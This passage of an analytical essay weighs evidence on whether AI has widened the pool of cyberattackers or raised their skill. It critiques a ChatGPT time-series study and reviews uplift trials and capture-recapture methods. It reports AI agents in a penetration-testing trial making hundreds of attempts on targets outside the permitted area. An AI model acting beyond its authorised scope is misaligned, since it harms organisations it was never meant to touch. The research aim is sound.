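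Mandiant's data also contain some indirect evidence on who the attackers are. Financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent of the attacker clusters it observed, while espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 per cent. An influx of new criminals should have pushed the financial share up. However, clusters with other or undetermined motives grew from 37 to 43 per cent, and these could include newcomers. Mandiant's clients are also organisations that can afford a major investigation, so a beginner who breaks into a dentist's office would not appear in its data.

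Attackers who can write their own tools with AI should have less need for ready-made ones. The share of Mandiant's investigations that involved Beacon, a popular commercial tool for controlling hacked machines, fell from 28 per cent in 2021 to 2 per cent in 2025. But half of that fall had happened by 2022. Google began tracking 714 new families of malware in 2025, 13 per cent more than the year before. AI may have contributed, but broader collection could also produce an increase of that size.

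Mandiant traces most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". This fits the data on entry methods, but does not rule out heavy use of AI after attackers break in.

### Since the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged it unclear whether AI had enabled attacks beyond the attackers' own skill level. When it came out in February 2026, the public evidence consisted largely of cases such as the ransomware seller and the disputed spying campaign. Gambit published its first account of the Mexican break-ins later that month.

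The cases since then have made the answer clearer for some attackers. JadePuffer's operator probably did more damage than they could have done without AI, and the criminals Google described may have obtained a zero-day that they could not have found themselves. For experienced ransomware crews, the new evidence still suggests that AI mainly makes them faster. Axios reports that, according to the security company Sygnia, a lone attacker used AI to complete a cloud attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. That comparison is Sygnia's estimate, since nobody observed the same person attempting the attack without AI.

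None of the annual datasets yet covers 2026, when most of these cases happened. McArdle expects the larger change in 2027. He argues that AI tools will find and exploit weaknesses in exposed systems so quickly that access to company networks will lose much of its market value, and that the number of ransomware groups will grow. If he is right, beginners will no longer have to buy or steal access, an obstacle that earlier chatbots did little to remove.

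## Did cybercrime jump when ChatGPT was released?

Individual cases cannot show whether attacks became more common overall. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) of the University of Cincinnati statistically compared reports of online abuse before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They found a sudden rise in both of their datasets. They believe their study is the first to support warnings about AI and cybercrime with data and statistical tests.

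### Fitting a line and extending it

Luu and Samuel used interrupted time series analysis, a method that health researchers often use when they cannot run a randomised trial. To estimate how a smoking ban in bars affected heart attacks, for example, a researcher fits a line to monthly heart attack admissions before the ban, extends it past the date of the ban, and treats the gap between the line and the later admissions as the effect. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, describe the method as suited to changes that happen at a clearly defined time.

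The usual equation is:

*Y = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × intervention + β3 × time after intervention + error*

Y is the number of reports in a given week, and "time" is the number of weeks since the data began. "Intervention" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. "Time after intervention" is 0 until the release and then counts the weeks since. The regression finds the four coefficients that best fit the weekly counts.

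| Coefficient | Meaning | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| β0 | Weekly level when the data begin | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| β1 | Weekly change before the release | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| β2 | Jump at the release | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| β3 | Change in the weekly trend after the release | −16,670 | +10.2 |

People who run servers use the website AbuseIPDB to report the IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) from which someone has attacked them. Luu and Samuel collected 464,190,074 of these reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. They also collected 281,115 reports from Chainabuse, a site for reporting cryptocurrency scams, covering January 2021 to October 2023.

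Luu and Samuel's β2 measures the jump at the release because the last term in their equation counts time from the release. If they had multiplied β3 by the time since the start of the data instead, β2 for AbuseIPDB would have been about 1.92 million, although the jump was 1.12 million. Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected their own equation in 2020 because the original version could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients.

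### A jump that fades

Before ChatGPT's release, the number of addresses reported to AbuseIPDB grew by 14,110 a week. After the release, the trend was 16,670 a week lower, so the number fell by 2,560 a week. The gap between the fitted line and the extended pre-release line therefore shrinks by 16,670 a week. The table gives both lines in millions of addresses a week.

| Weeks after the release | Old trend, extended | Fitted line | Gap |
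|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 5.73 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 4.95 | 5.67 | 0.72 |
| 48 (the data end) | 5.29 | 5.61 | 0.32 |
| 67 (March 2024) | 5.55 | 5.56 | 0 |

The jump at ChatGPT's release was 1.12 million, or 24 per cent of the expected level. It then shrank by 16,670 a week, and by the end of the data about 71 per cent of it had gone. Luu and Samuel call this decline "trivial" because they compare a single week's decline with the whole jump. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed 67 weeks after the release.

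The decline is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.079, meaning that if the trend had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a weekly fall of 35,300 to a weekly rise of 1,960. A weekly fall of 35,300 would close the gap in 32 weeks, but a weekly rise would never close it. The growth before the release is also uncertain (p = 0.057), so the line that Luu and Samuel extended could be too steep or too shallow.

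Luu and Samuel hypothesized that the release of generative AI would be associated with an overall increase in malicious activity, but they did not say beforehand whether they expected a sudden jump, a gradual rise or both. Lopez Bernal and colleagues call specifying this in advance essential and say that researchers often fail to do it. Without it, very different results can count as support: the gap shrank on AbuseIPDB and grew on Chainabuse, and Luu and Samuel took both as confirmation.

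A sudden jump is also a less plausible effect of the first ChatGPT than a gradual rise. For the count to jump within days, criminals would have had to learn about the chatbot, find a use for it, launch attacks and get reported in that time. If the effect spread as more criminals started using the tool, the count would rise gradually. Growth in AbuseIPDB reports slowed instead.

### Machines, not people

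An IP address identifies an internet connection, and usually a machine, not a person. According to AbuseIPDB, attackers use automated software to scan millions of targets around the clock, often from hacked servers and botnets. One criminal who takes over 50,000 home routers can add 50,000 addresses to the list. The 1.12 million extra addresses could therefore have come from a few people, none of whom had to be new attackers. Such software was widely used long before ChatGPT, so it is unclear what ChatGPT would have added.

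Many of the reporters are also machines. According to AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, server owners can set up their systems to report attackers to the site automatically. The site asks users to report a persistent attacker about once a day, so the same address can appear in the data repeatedly. A free account can currently send 1,000 reports a day, or 7,000 a week. If the limit was the same in 2022, 160 new accounts reporting at that limit would have filed 1.12 million reports a week. In the four-factor product, this would be a rise in visibility.

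Automatic reporting also weakens Luu and Samuel's explanation for the later decline. They suggest that people became more aware of AI-driven scams and that security systems improved. But public awareness has little effect on software that scans servers, and better detection systems should send more reports.

The way they collected the data could also have produced a jump. AbuseIPDB publishes figures for only the latest 30 days, so Luu and Samuel took older ones from copies of its pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which does not copy every page every day. They do not report how many days were missing. If the archive held five of the seven daily lists in a typical week before the release and six afterwards, the weekly total would rise by 20 per cent, close to the 24 per cent they found, without any change in attacks.

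Finally, the AbuseIPDB data contain only one December, and it comes right after the cut-off. If reports rise every December, perhaps because of Christmas shopping, the seasonal rise would appear in the regression as an effect of ChatGPT.

Some of the increase may still have been real. APWG's count of phishing sites also peaked in early 2023, 20 per cent above the previous quarter, and two sources that collect reports in different ways are less likely to have the same gaps. This is evidence that attacks rose that winter, but it doesn't show why.

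### Where the scam reports came from

A more basic problem is that Luu and Samuel's Chainabuse data begin in January 2021, more than 16 months before the site's launch. TRM Labs' *Crypto Industry Leaders Champion Free Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool, Chainabuse* (2022) announced the launch on 18 May 2022, with "hundreds of reports" available. Luu and Samuel's model already gives 529 reports a week in January 2021, so those reports must have come from somewhere else.

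The likely source is BitcoinAbuse, an older site for reporting Bitcoin addresses that criminals used. TRM Labs (2023), the company behind Chainabuse, announced in October 2023 that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined all the earlier reports on one platform. If Luu and Samuel's series uses this combined data, its first 72 weeks contain reports from one site and the later weeks contain reports from two. In that case, an increase in reports as the newer site became known would have looked like an increase in scams.

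Records from BitcoinAbuse alone make this more likely. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) collected about 86 per cent of the site's reports and estimated the share collected for each year. Dividing the yearly counts by these shares gives approximate totals. The 2023 figure only runs to early June, when BitcoinAbuse began sending its users to Chainabuse.

| Year | Reports to BitcoinAbuse | Per week |
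|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77,200 | 1,480 |
| 2020 | 102,700 | 1,960 |
| 2021 | 54,400 | 1,040 |
| 2022 | 67,000 | 1,280 |
| 2023, to early June | 14,000 | 630 |

Reports to BitcoinAbuse fell by half in the months after ChatGPT's release, while in Luu and Samuel's model, Chainabuse received roughly 1,900 a week. If AI had caused a sudden wave of cryptocurrency scams, both sites should have received more reports. Users moving from BitcoinAbuse to Chainabuse could explain the drop, but that would also have raised Chainabuse's count without any increase in scams. Reports had also fallen by almost half between 2020 and 2021, so large swings in this kind of data can happen without AI.

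BitcoinAbuse did not check the reports people submitted, and Gomez and colleagues found that spam dominated three of its six categories, including ransomware.

The Chainabuse analysis also has an unexplained gap. In a regression of this type, the fitted values always add up to the same total as the data. For AbuseIPDB, the published coefficients give a total of about 470 million reports, close to the 464 million that Luu and Samuel collected. For Chainabuse, they give about 163,000, which is 42 per cent fewer than the 281,115 in the dataset. The regression may have used only part of the data, but Luu and Samuel do not mention leaving any out.

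The collapse of FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, could also have increased scam reports. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out, and its customers lost access to their money. This made them obvious targets for a type of scam, described by Gomez and colleagues, in which the fraudster promises to recover money the victim has already lost. The bankruptcy may also have made people more alert to fraud and more willing to report it. The weekly counts vary so much that the effects of two events less than three weeks apart are nearly impossible to separate.

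### What Luu and Samuel checked

Luu and Samuel did test their results in two ways. One was to refit the data with an ARIMA model, which allows each week's count to depend on the week before. Ordinary regression treats every week as a fresh piece of evidence, but a busy week tends to follow another busy week. On AbuseIPDB, the correlation between neighbouring weeks was about 0.6. A standard approximation gives the number of independent weeks that would carry as much information about an average:

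*independent weeks = weeks × (1 − correlation) ÷ (1 + correlation)*

For 95 weeks, this is 95 × 0.4 ÷ 1.6, or about 24. The jump of 1.12 million remained statistically significant in the ARIMA model, although its margin of error grew by about a quarter.

The ARIMA check may be weaker than it looks, because its coefficients for AbuseIPDB match the original ones to every printed digit. That rarely happens when two methods weigh the data differently, so the software may have stopped at its starting values instead of finding a new best fit.

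For Chainabuse, Luu and Samuel also controlled for the price of bitcoin, because fraudsters have more to gain when prices are high. The jump fell only slightly, from 722 to 700 reports a week, but its confidence interval widened to between 58 and 1,342. The jump was still significant, but the rising trend after the release was not (p = 0.26), although they write that their findings remain significant in these models. Controlling for the price also does not remove the effect of a bankruptcy that left customers without their savings.

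They present the hypothesis as an association, warn that "causality must be interpreted with caution" and accept that their data may not capture every confounder. Elsewhere, however, they write of generative AI's "adverse effects" on cybercrime, which implies causation. The data support a rise in reports around the end of 2022, but the analysis cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to it.

### Comparison series, placebo dates and a stated delay

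*Effectiveness of brief interventions*, a review of drug treatment research, reprints a checklist that health researchers use for studies of this kind. Reviewers use it to check whether the event was independent of other changes, whether the researchers specified the shape of the effect in advance, and whether the event was unlikely to affect data collection. The Luu and Samuel study fails the first two criteria. It may also fail the third, because publicity about AI scams could make people more likely to report fraud.

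The best protection against other events is a comparison series, a second set of counts that the same outside events would affect but the event under study would not. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* shows how results can mislead without one. In one study, respected doctors recommended better heart attack drugs to their colleagues, and prescribing improved, but it also improved in hospitals that had not taken part. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* studied a reform of England's health service and used Scotland as the comparison, because the law did not apply there.

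AbuseIPDB accepts reports of many kinds of attack, which would allow a similar comparison. A chatbot could plausibly help with phishing but would add little to automated password guessing, which simple programs have done for decades. Suppose phishing reports rose by 50 per cent after ChatGPT's release and password-guessing reports rose by 24 per cent. New reporters and better archiving would affect both, so dividing 1.50 by 1.24 leaves a rise of 21 per cent that might be due to AI.

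In *Are We in Control?* (2026), Manca, Mackay and Lewsey used simulated data to test four of the ways to build the comparison into the regression. One is to subtract the comparison series from the main one and fit the usual equation to the difference.

Researchers can also run the same regression on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If the method often finds large jumps on such dates, a jump on 30 November 2022 means little. A simple way to express the result is:

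*chance of a jump this large = (placebo jumps at least as large + 1) ÷ (placebo dates + 1)*

If none of 20 placebo dates has a jump at least as large as ChatGPT's, the result is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. If six do, it is 7 ÷ 21, or 33 per cent. The AbuseIPDB data begin only 48 weeks before the release, which leaves too few placebo dates with enough data on both sides. A longer history would provide more of them and would also show whether reports rise every December.

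*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) took a similar approach to journalism. It looked for changes in 175 features of headlines after the two products came out, using the releases of earlier, little-used models as controls. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 18 of its 350 regressions would look significant by chance alone, which is a good reason to check what the method finds on other dates.

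The third requirement is to state in advance how long the effect should take. Forum data offer a rough guide. Hughes and colleagues found that discussions of AI changed around the releases of Google's Bard, Meta's first Llama model and Anthropic's Claude 2, between February and July 2023. The changes were in threads about chatbot quality, AI search, automated article writing and the detection of AI text, not about breaking into computers. A researcher might therefore leave out the first three to six months after ChatGPT's release and compare the periods before and after that gap. They would need to choose the delay before looking at the attack counts, because trying several delays and reporting the best one creates the same problem as trying many dates.

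### Later studies

Other researchers do not appear to have repeated the test on attack counts with these safeguards, or with data from the period of coding agents. Researchers still use the method to study online crime. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) examined a campaign of warnings to people looking for child sexual abuse material on the dark web. When the campaign began, there was no clear change in the rate at which users triggered the warnings (an odds ratio of 0.92, where 1 would mean no change, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.75 to 1.13). The researchers adjusted their margins of error for correlation between neighbouring days. The campaign also had a definite first day, which made its effect easier to test than that of AI.

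Changes in AI are becoming harder to tie to a single date. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, but coding agents spread over many months, and criminals took up particular tools at different times. A researcher could choose January 2026, when Claude became popular on criminal forums, or April, when Mythos Preview showed a jump in hacking ability. With so many possible dates, someone who chose after seeing the attack counts could easily find one that coincided with a jump in attacks.

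## What evidence would settle whether the pool has widened or the ceiling has risen?

If AI had brought in many new attackers, attack counts would probably rise. They could also rise because a big ransomware brand broke up or a reporting site became better known. An observation supports a hypothesis only so far as it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of these two chances the likelihood ratio, and it determines how far a belief should move:

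*odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)*

Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent confident that AI has widened the pool of attackers. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Observation | Chance if the pool has widened | Chance otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record number of leak sites | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
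| No record | 20% | 40% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Many first-time offenders with no criminal contacts or bought tools | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| Few such offenders | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 34% |

A record number of leak sites is only weak evidence that the pool of attackers has widened, because takedowns, rebranding and leaked code also produce new sites. The absence of a record would be stronger evidence against widening, since a wider pool should usually have produced one. Many first-time offenders without criminal contacts or bought tools would be strong evidence that the pool has widened, because little else would explain them.

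The result depends heavily on the "otherwise" column, which researchers can estimate only from records made before ChatGPT, when teenagers were already breaking into companies. If police would find many such offenders in one year out of four even without AI, the likelihood ratio would be 2 instead of 10, and the belief would rise only to 67 per cent.

If ten security companies announced a record number of leak sites, their announcements would provide little more evidence than one, because the companies copy most of their data from the same criminals' websites. A reader who treated the announcements as independent and multiplied the odds by 1.33 for each would become 95 per cent confident, which the evidence would not justify.

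### Observations that separate the hypotheses

The most useful measurements are those for which the hypotheses predict different results.

| What to measure | Wider pool | Higher ceiling | Higher output | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of first-time offenders | More have no training, contacts or bought tools | As before | As before | As before |
| Attacks per attacker | Steady or lower | Steady | Higher | Steady |
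| Spread of skill within one attack | Wider, with expert code beside beginners' mistakes | Higher skill at the hardest stages | As before | As before |
| Techniques never seen before | No increase | More, from more groups | No increase | No increase |
| Prices of basic criminal services | Simple code cheaper, stolen logins dearer, more separate buyers | Little change | Stolen logins dearer, same buyers ordering more | Within the usual range |

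Some evidence on attacks per attacker already exists. According to OODA Loop, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. Following the same groups over time is the right way to test for higher output, but the groups may also have hired more people, or TeamT5 may have become better at recognising their work. A comparison with similar groups that did not adopt AI would help. If those groups' attacks grew by half while the AI users' attacks doubled, AI could account for an increase of about a third (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33).

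Prices could also give a rough idea of a market's size. The blog post *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* suggests measuring how far the price of stolen card numbers falls when 100 million new ones suddenly go on sale. Suppose the price usually falls by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in supply, and this time it falls by 10 per cent. The new cards must then have increased supply by about 20 per cent, so about 500 million were on sale before. Repeating the calculation for stolen logins every few years could show whether the trade had grown, though not how many people were in it.

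Experts disagree most about the quantities that matter here, such as the number of attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, built from the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the harm done. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each factor, discussed their answers and estimated again. They disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent and quantities have no such limit.

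For the other risk models, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate the experts. Across all nine risk models, AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than highly skilled ones, or the reverse. These results are estimates and do not test the hypotheses, but the experts' disagreement suggests that a measured count of attackers would be especially valuable.

### Estimating a hidden population

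Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by netting some, marking them, releasing them and netting again. The share of marked fish in the second catch shows roughly what share of all the fish they caught the first time. The same method, called capture–recapture, can work with two lists of attackers:

*N = n1 × n2 ÷ m*

The overlap between two lists of attackers gives an estimate of the total number. Suppose the police have a list of 200 attackers, an AI company has a list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The police list therefore includes a fifth of the company's attackers. If it also includes a fifth of all attackers, there are 1,000 in total. Even if everyone on both lists is matched correctly, chance leaves a margin of error of about 30 per cent, so this method would probably miss a rise from 1,000 attackers to 1,200.

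The method also assumes that researchers can recognise a person who appears on both lists, and that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other.

| What happens | People matched | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half the people on both lists use different names | 15 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| The company passes names to the police | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |
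| Neither source can see another 1,000 attackers | 30 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The last problem also arises in research on other crimes. *Estimating the size of criminal populations* applied the method to fugitives and street prostitutes, and warned that a potentially large pool of "cryptic criminals" leaves almost no trace in police records. Offenders may also change their behaviour after meeting the police, which makes a second capture less likely. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) notes that lists of arrests are seldom random samples of a hidden population, and proposes asking members of the population about other people they know, whom researchers identify by a code made from a phone number and a few personal details. Researchers might be able to identify hackers by a coded username instead, if enough hackers would answer.

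Errors matter less for measuring growth if they are the same every year. If researchers miss half of the matches every year, every estimate is double the true number, but the growth rate is still correct. If they find 50 per cent of the matches one year and 40 per cent the next, because attackers change names more often, the estimate rises by 25 per cent without any new attackers.

Macdonald (2016) tried the approach on cybercriminals in a master's thesis about three websites that trade in stolen financial data. The aim was to estimate how many buyers, sellers, money launderers and helpers were active in a year. The thesis used Zelterman's estimator, which needs only one list and works from how often each person appears on it:

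*N = people seen ÷ (1 − e^(−2 × people seen twice ÷ people seen once))*

If a market's records show 140 buyers, of whom 100 appear once and 25 twice, the formula gives about 356 buyers in total. Macdonald found few people on more than one website and concluded that the market was much larger than it looked. Aliases could produce the same result, because a buyer who opens a new account for every purchase looks like several people who each bought once.

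Counting victims is easier because companies seldom change their names. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) matched Dutch victims from 2019 to 2022 across police reports, the cases of a leading incident response firm, and leak sites, and found 477 different attacks. Among large companies, 48 victims were on the police list, 11 were on the firm's list, and 10 were on both. Estimating the total from the overlap between those two lists gives 53 attacks, fewer than the 57 already known from all three sources. The estimate is too low because the two lists are linked, since nearly every large victim that called the firm also went to the police.

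Meurs and colleagues' full model, which uses all three lists and allows for such links, estimates 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on medium-sized ones. About 40 per cent of these appear in the records. They consider this consistent with the national survey, but the survey put the yearly risk for large companies at 3.2 per cent, while their estimate was 1.3 per cent. Some survey respondents may have counted failed attacks.

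Meurs and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of about 2,700 attacks on small companies is unreliable. Only 12 of the 332 known small victims appear on more than one list, and adding one more link between lists to the model raises the number of unseen attacks from about 2,400 to 12,000. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on the wider-pool hypothesis, because beginners are most likely to attack small companies.

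The Dutch data end a month after ChatGPT's release, so they could serve as a baseline. Repeating the study for 2023 to 2026 would show whether the share of attacks that reach the records has changed. This would give the visibility factor in the four-factor product, but not the number of attackers.

### When access to AI changes suddenly

A sudden change in who can use a model can serve as a natural experiment. It can be more informative than ChatGPT's release if it affects only some attackers, because the others provide a comparison group.

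A mass ban by an AI company could provide some of this evidence. Suppose a company bans a group of phishers and can link their accounts to the websites they ran. In the following month, their new phishing sites fall from 100 to 60, while those of similar phishers who kept their accounts fall from 100 to 90. The ban then reduced the group's new sites by about a third (0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.67). The banned phishers' later behavior helps to separate the hypotheses. Experienced criminals should go back to their old tools and work more slowly, while people who could not attack without AI should stop unless they find another model.

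The ideal comparison group would be detected attackers whom the company had randomly chosen not to ban yet, but a company could hardly justify leaving known attackers active for a study. Accounts that it detected and banned a few weeks later are a more acceptable comparison, although attackers who avoid detection longer are probably more skilled.

Regional blocks, by contrast, have the advantage of applying to everyone in a country, careful or careless. Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023, and economists used the interruption to study programmers on GitHub. Some Italians got round the block with tools that hide a user's location, and attackers could easily do the same. To study attackers this way, researchers would also need to know which ones were in Italy, and attack data rarely show that.

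Releasing a downloadable model increases access and cannot be reversed. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) describes it as rivalling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost. AISI chose it as one of two candidates for the strongest downloadable model for hacking. Axios presents the release as lowering the barrier to entry, a prediction that attack data would have to confirm.

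A downloadable model should matter most for work that commercial services refuse to do, such as building ransomware, and much less for phishing emails, which other models could already write well. If ransomware grew after June and phishing did not, that pattern would be better evidence of the model's effect than a rise in either one alone. But phishing sites jumped in June, and ransomware listings reached a record the following quarter. To test whether GLM-5.2 was the cause, a study would need the comparison series and placebo dates that the ChatGPT study lacked. It would also have to separate GLM-5.2's effect from those of several other strong models released that spring.

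### Rating attacks without knowing about the AI

Incident responders could score attackers' skill on a fixed scale, but knowing that AI had helped might lead some to give the attacker less credit and others to be more impressed by the result. To avoid this, one team would remove prompts, dates and other clues from the case files and record the evidence of AI separately. A second team would then rate a mixture of cases from before and after 2022 without knowing which were which.

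A trial of penetration testers, professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission, offers a model for the scoring. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, had two experts independently rate 128 security findings on a five-level scale, from information of little consequence to complete control of a target. The experts agreed on 115 findings, or 89.8 per cent. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts it:

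*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Yu and colleagues reported a high kappa of 0.859, which suggests that experts can apply a fixed scale consistently. But the experts were rating how serious each finding was, and a person's skill is harder to judge.

Raters should also score each stage of an attack separately, because an average can hide the difference between a beginner with AI and an ordinary criminal. In this invented example, scores run from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

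| Attacker | Getting in | Moving through the network | Avoiding detection | Extortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an AI agent | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary criminal without AI | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The JadePuffer attack combined a quick break-in with botched extortion, which matches the uneven profile in the first row. A careless expert could produce the same scores, so raters would also need evidence of the attacker's history. The test will become less useful as agents improve, because an agent that handles all four stages well would give a beginner an expert's profile.

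Attackers can also benefit from one another's work. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one model used the progress a different model had made on the same target. If this happened in a real network, raters could credit the second attacker with the first one's skill.

### Trials with and without AI

Randomised trials can show what the same kind of person can do with and without AI, which attack records cannot. The RAND trial commissioned by AISI measured both how fast people worked and how many finished. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three chains of hacking tasks. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained people. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

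These results fit the wider-pool hypothesis, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. If 20 per cent of novices could finish without AI and 38 per cent with it, a trial would need nearly 100 novices in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and RAND suggests that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, which is different from helping them throughout an attack.

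RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, and its findings on the harder tasks were out of date within a month. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, with simple instructions containing no meaningful hacking knowledge. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do tasks that technically trained people using chatbots failed at in 2025.

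That is strong evidence about the agent, but the researchers ran it themselves, so they did not measure how many novices would succeed with it. The simulated targets also had no active defenders. OpenAI's latest models have now beaten even AISI's hardest simulated network, so a new trial would need harder tasks and active defenders. Otherwise, almost every novice with a leading agent might finish.

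In a trial published in November 2026, Yu and colleagues recruited 40 testers who already had experience, paired those with similar experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All 40 had eight hours to attack the same simulated company.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
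| Testers who found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who attacked targets outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Attempts on such targets | 505 | 8 |

AI helped the typical tester a great deal, especially in getting further into the network, where early chatbots offered little help. The top scorer did not use AI, so the trial provides no evidence that AI raised the ceiling. However, that is only one person, and a stronger model might have changed the result. The DeepSeek agent working alone scored 76 but never got into the internal network. The OpenAI models did not have this limit in AISI's test.

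Four testers made 87 per cent of the attempts outside the permitted area. If criminals' agents stray in the same way, a few people could set off alarms at many organisations they never meant to attack, and defenders might mistake this for a growing number of attackers.

Competitions provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Hack The Box, a hacking training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in its NeuroGrid contest. It found that 73.3 per cent of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved 3.2 times as much as the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times as much among the top 5 per cent, which looks like a larger gain for the less skilled. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite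 cyber teams but hinders rookies*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same contest, emphasising the productivity of experienced groups.

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Top AI teams were several times faster than top human teams, while AI teams as a whole were slightly slower than human teams. AI's advantage is larger among top teams when measured by speed, but larger among other teams when measured by challenges solved. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and low-ranked teams are not necessarily beginners.

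Researchers should state which quantity they want to estimate before a trial starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean either a gain in people's capabilities, often dangerous ones, or any measurable gain in performance. To test the wider-pool hypothesis, a trial should estimate the share of novices who complete a whole attack only because they have AI. Individual cases cannot provide that estimate, though they can show how a beginner learns. For example, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework on competition tasks.

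Even a perfect trial leaves out the decision to commit a crime:

*new attackers = people who gain the ability × share of them who choose to attack*

If AI gives a million people the ability to carry out cyberattacks and one in 10,000 uses it, there are 100 new attackers. If one in 1,000 uses it, there are 1,000. Trials can help estimate how many people gain the ability, but they provide almost no evidence of what share would use it, because participants are volunteers who know that what they are doing is legal.

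### Who would have to share what

Each organisation holds part of the evidence, and most of the designs depend on matching records between them.

| Who holds the data | What they would have to share | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Monthly hacking bans with reasons and risk scores; coded usernames, wallet addresses and domains | Size of the attacker population; effects of bans |
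| Police | Suspects' records, training, contacts, bought tools and use of AI | Experience of first-time offenders |
| Incident response firms and insurers | Case files with identifying details removed, including small victims | Skill at each stage; new techniques |
| Governments that require payment reports | Coded names of victims who paid | Visibility |
| Forum researchers | Prices and numbers of separate buyers, back to before 2022 | Demand from newcomers |

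The codes would let organisations find matches without exchanging full lists of names. RAND recommends that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. It would be much more useful if it also covered attacks with no known AI use, because AI cases alone provide no comparison group. Police would also have to ask every suspect the same questions, since asking about AI only when it seems likely would exaggerate its importance.

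### What would prove each hypothesis wrong

The wider-pool hypothesis would fail if the share of first-time offenders without training, contacts or bought tools were no higher for attacks in 2026 and 2027 than for attacks before ChatGPT, and if estimates of the total number of attackers also stayed flat. Both measures would have to cover people who attack small companies. A flat number of arrests would not be enough, since police may miss newcomers. If the hypothesis failed this test, a trial showing that novices are capable of attacks would not change the result, because they may never use that ability.

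The most advanced attacks are the decisive test of the higher-ceiling hypothesis. It would fail if blind raters judged the best attacks of 2026 and 2027 to be no more skilled than those of 2019 to 2022, and if no new kinds of groups were finding unknown flaws for themselves. Because the best attackers can stay hidden for more than a year, researchers could not reach a verdict on 2026 until at least 2028.

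The claim that AI raises attackers' output would be wrong if attacks per person rose no more among attackers who adopted AI than among similar attackers who did not. The count has to be per person because a gang that attacks as often as before with half the staff has doubled each member's output.

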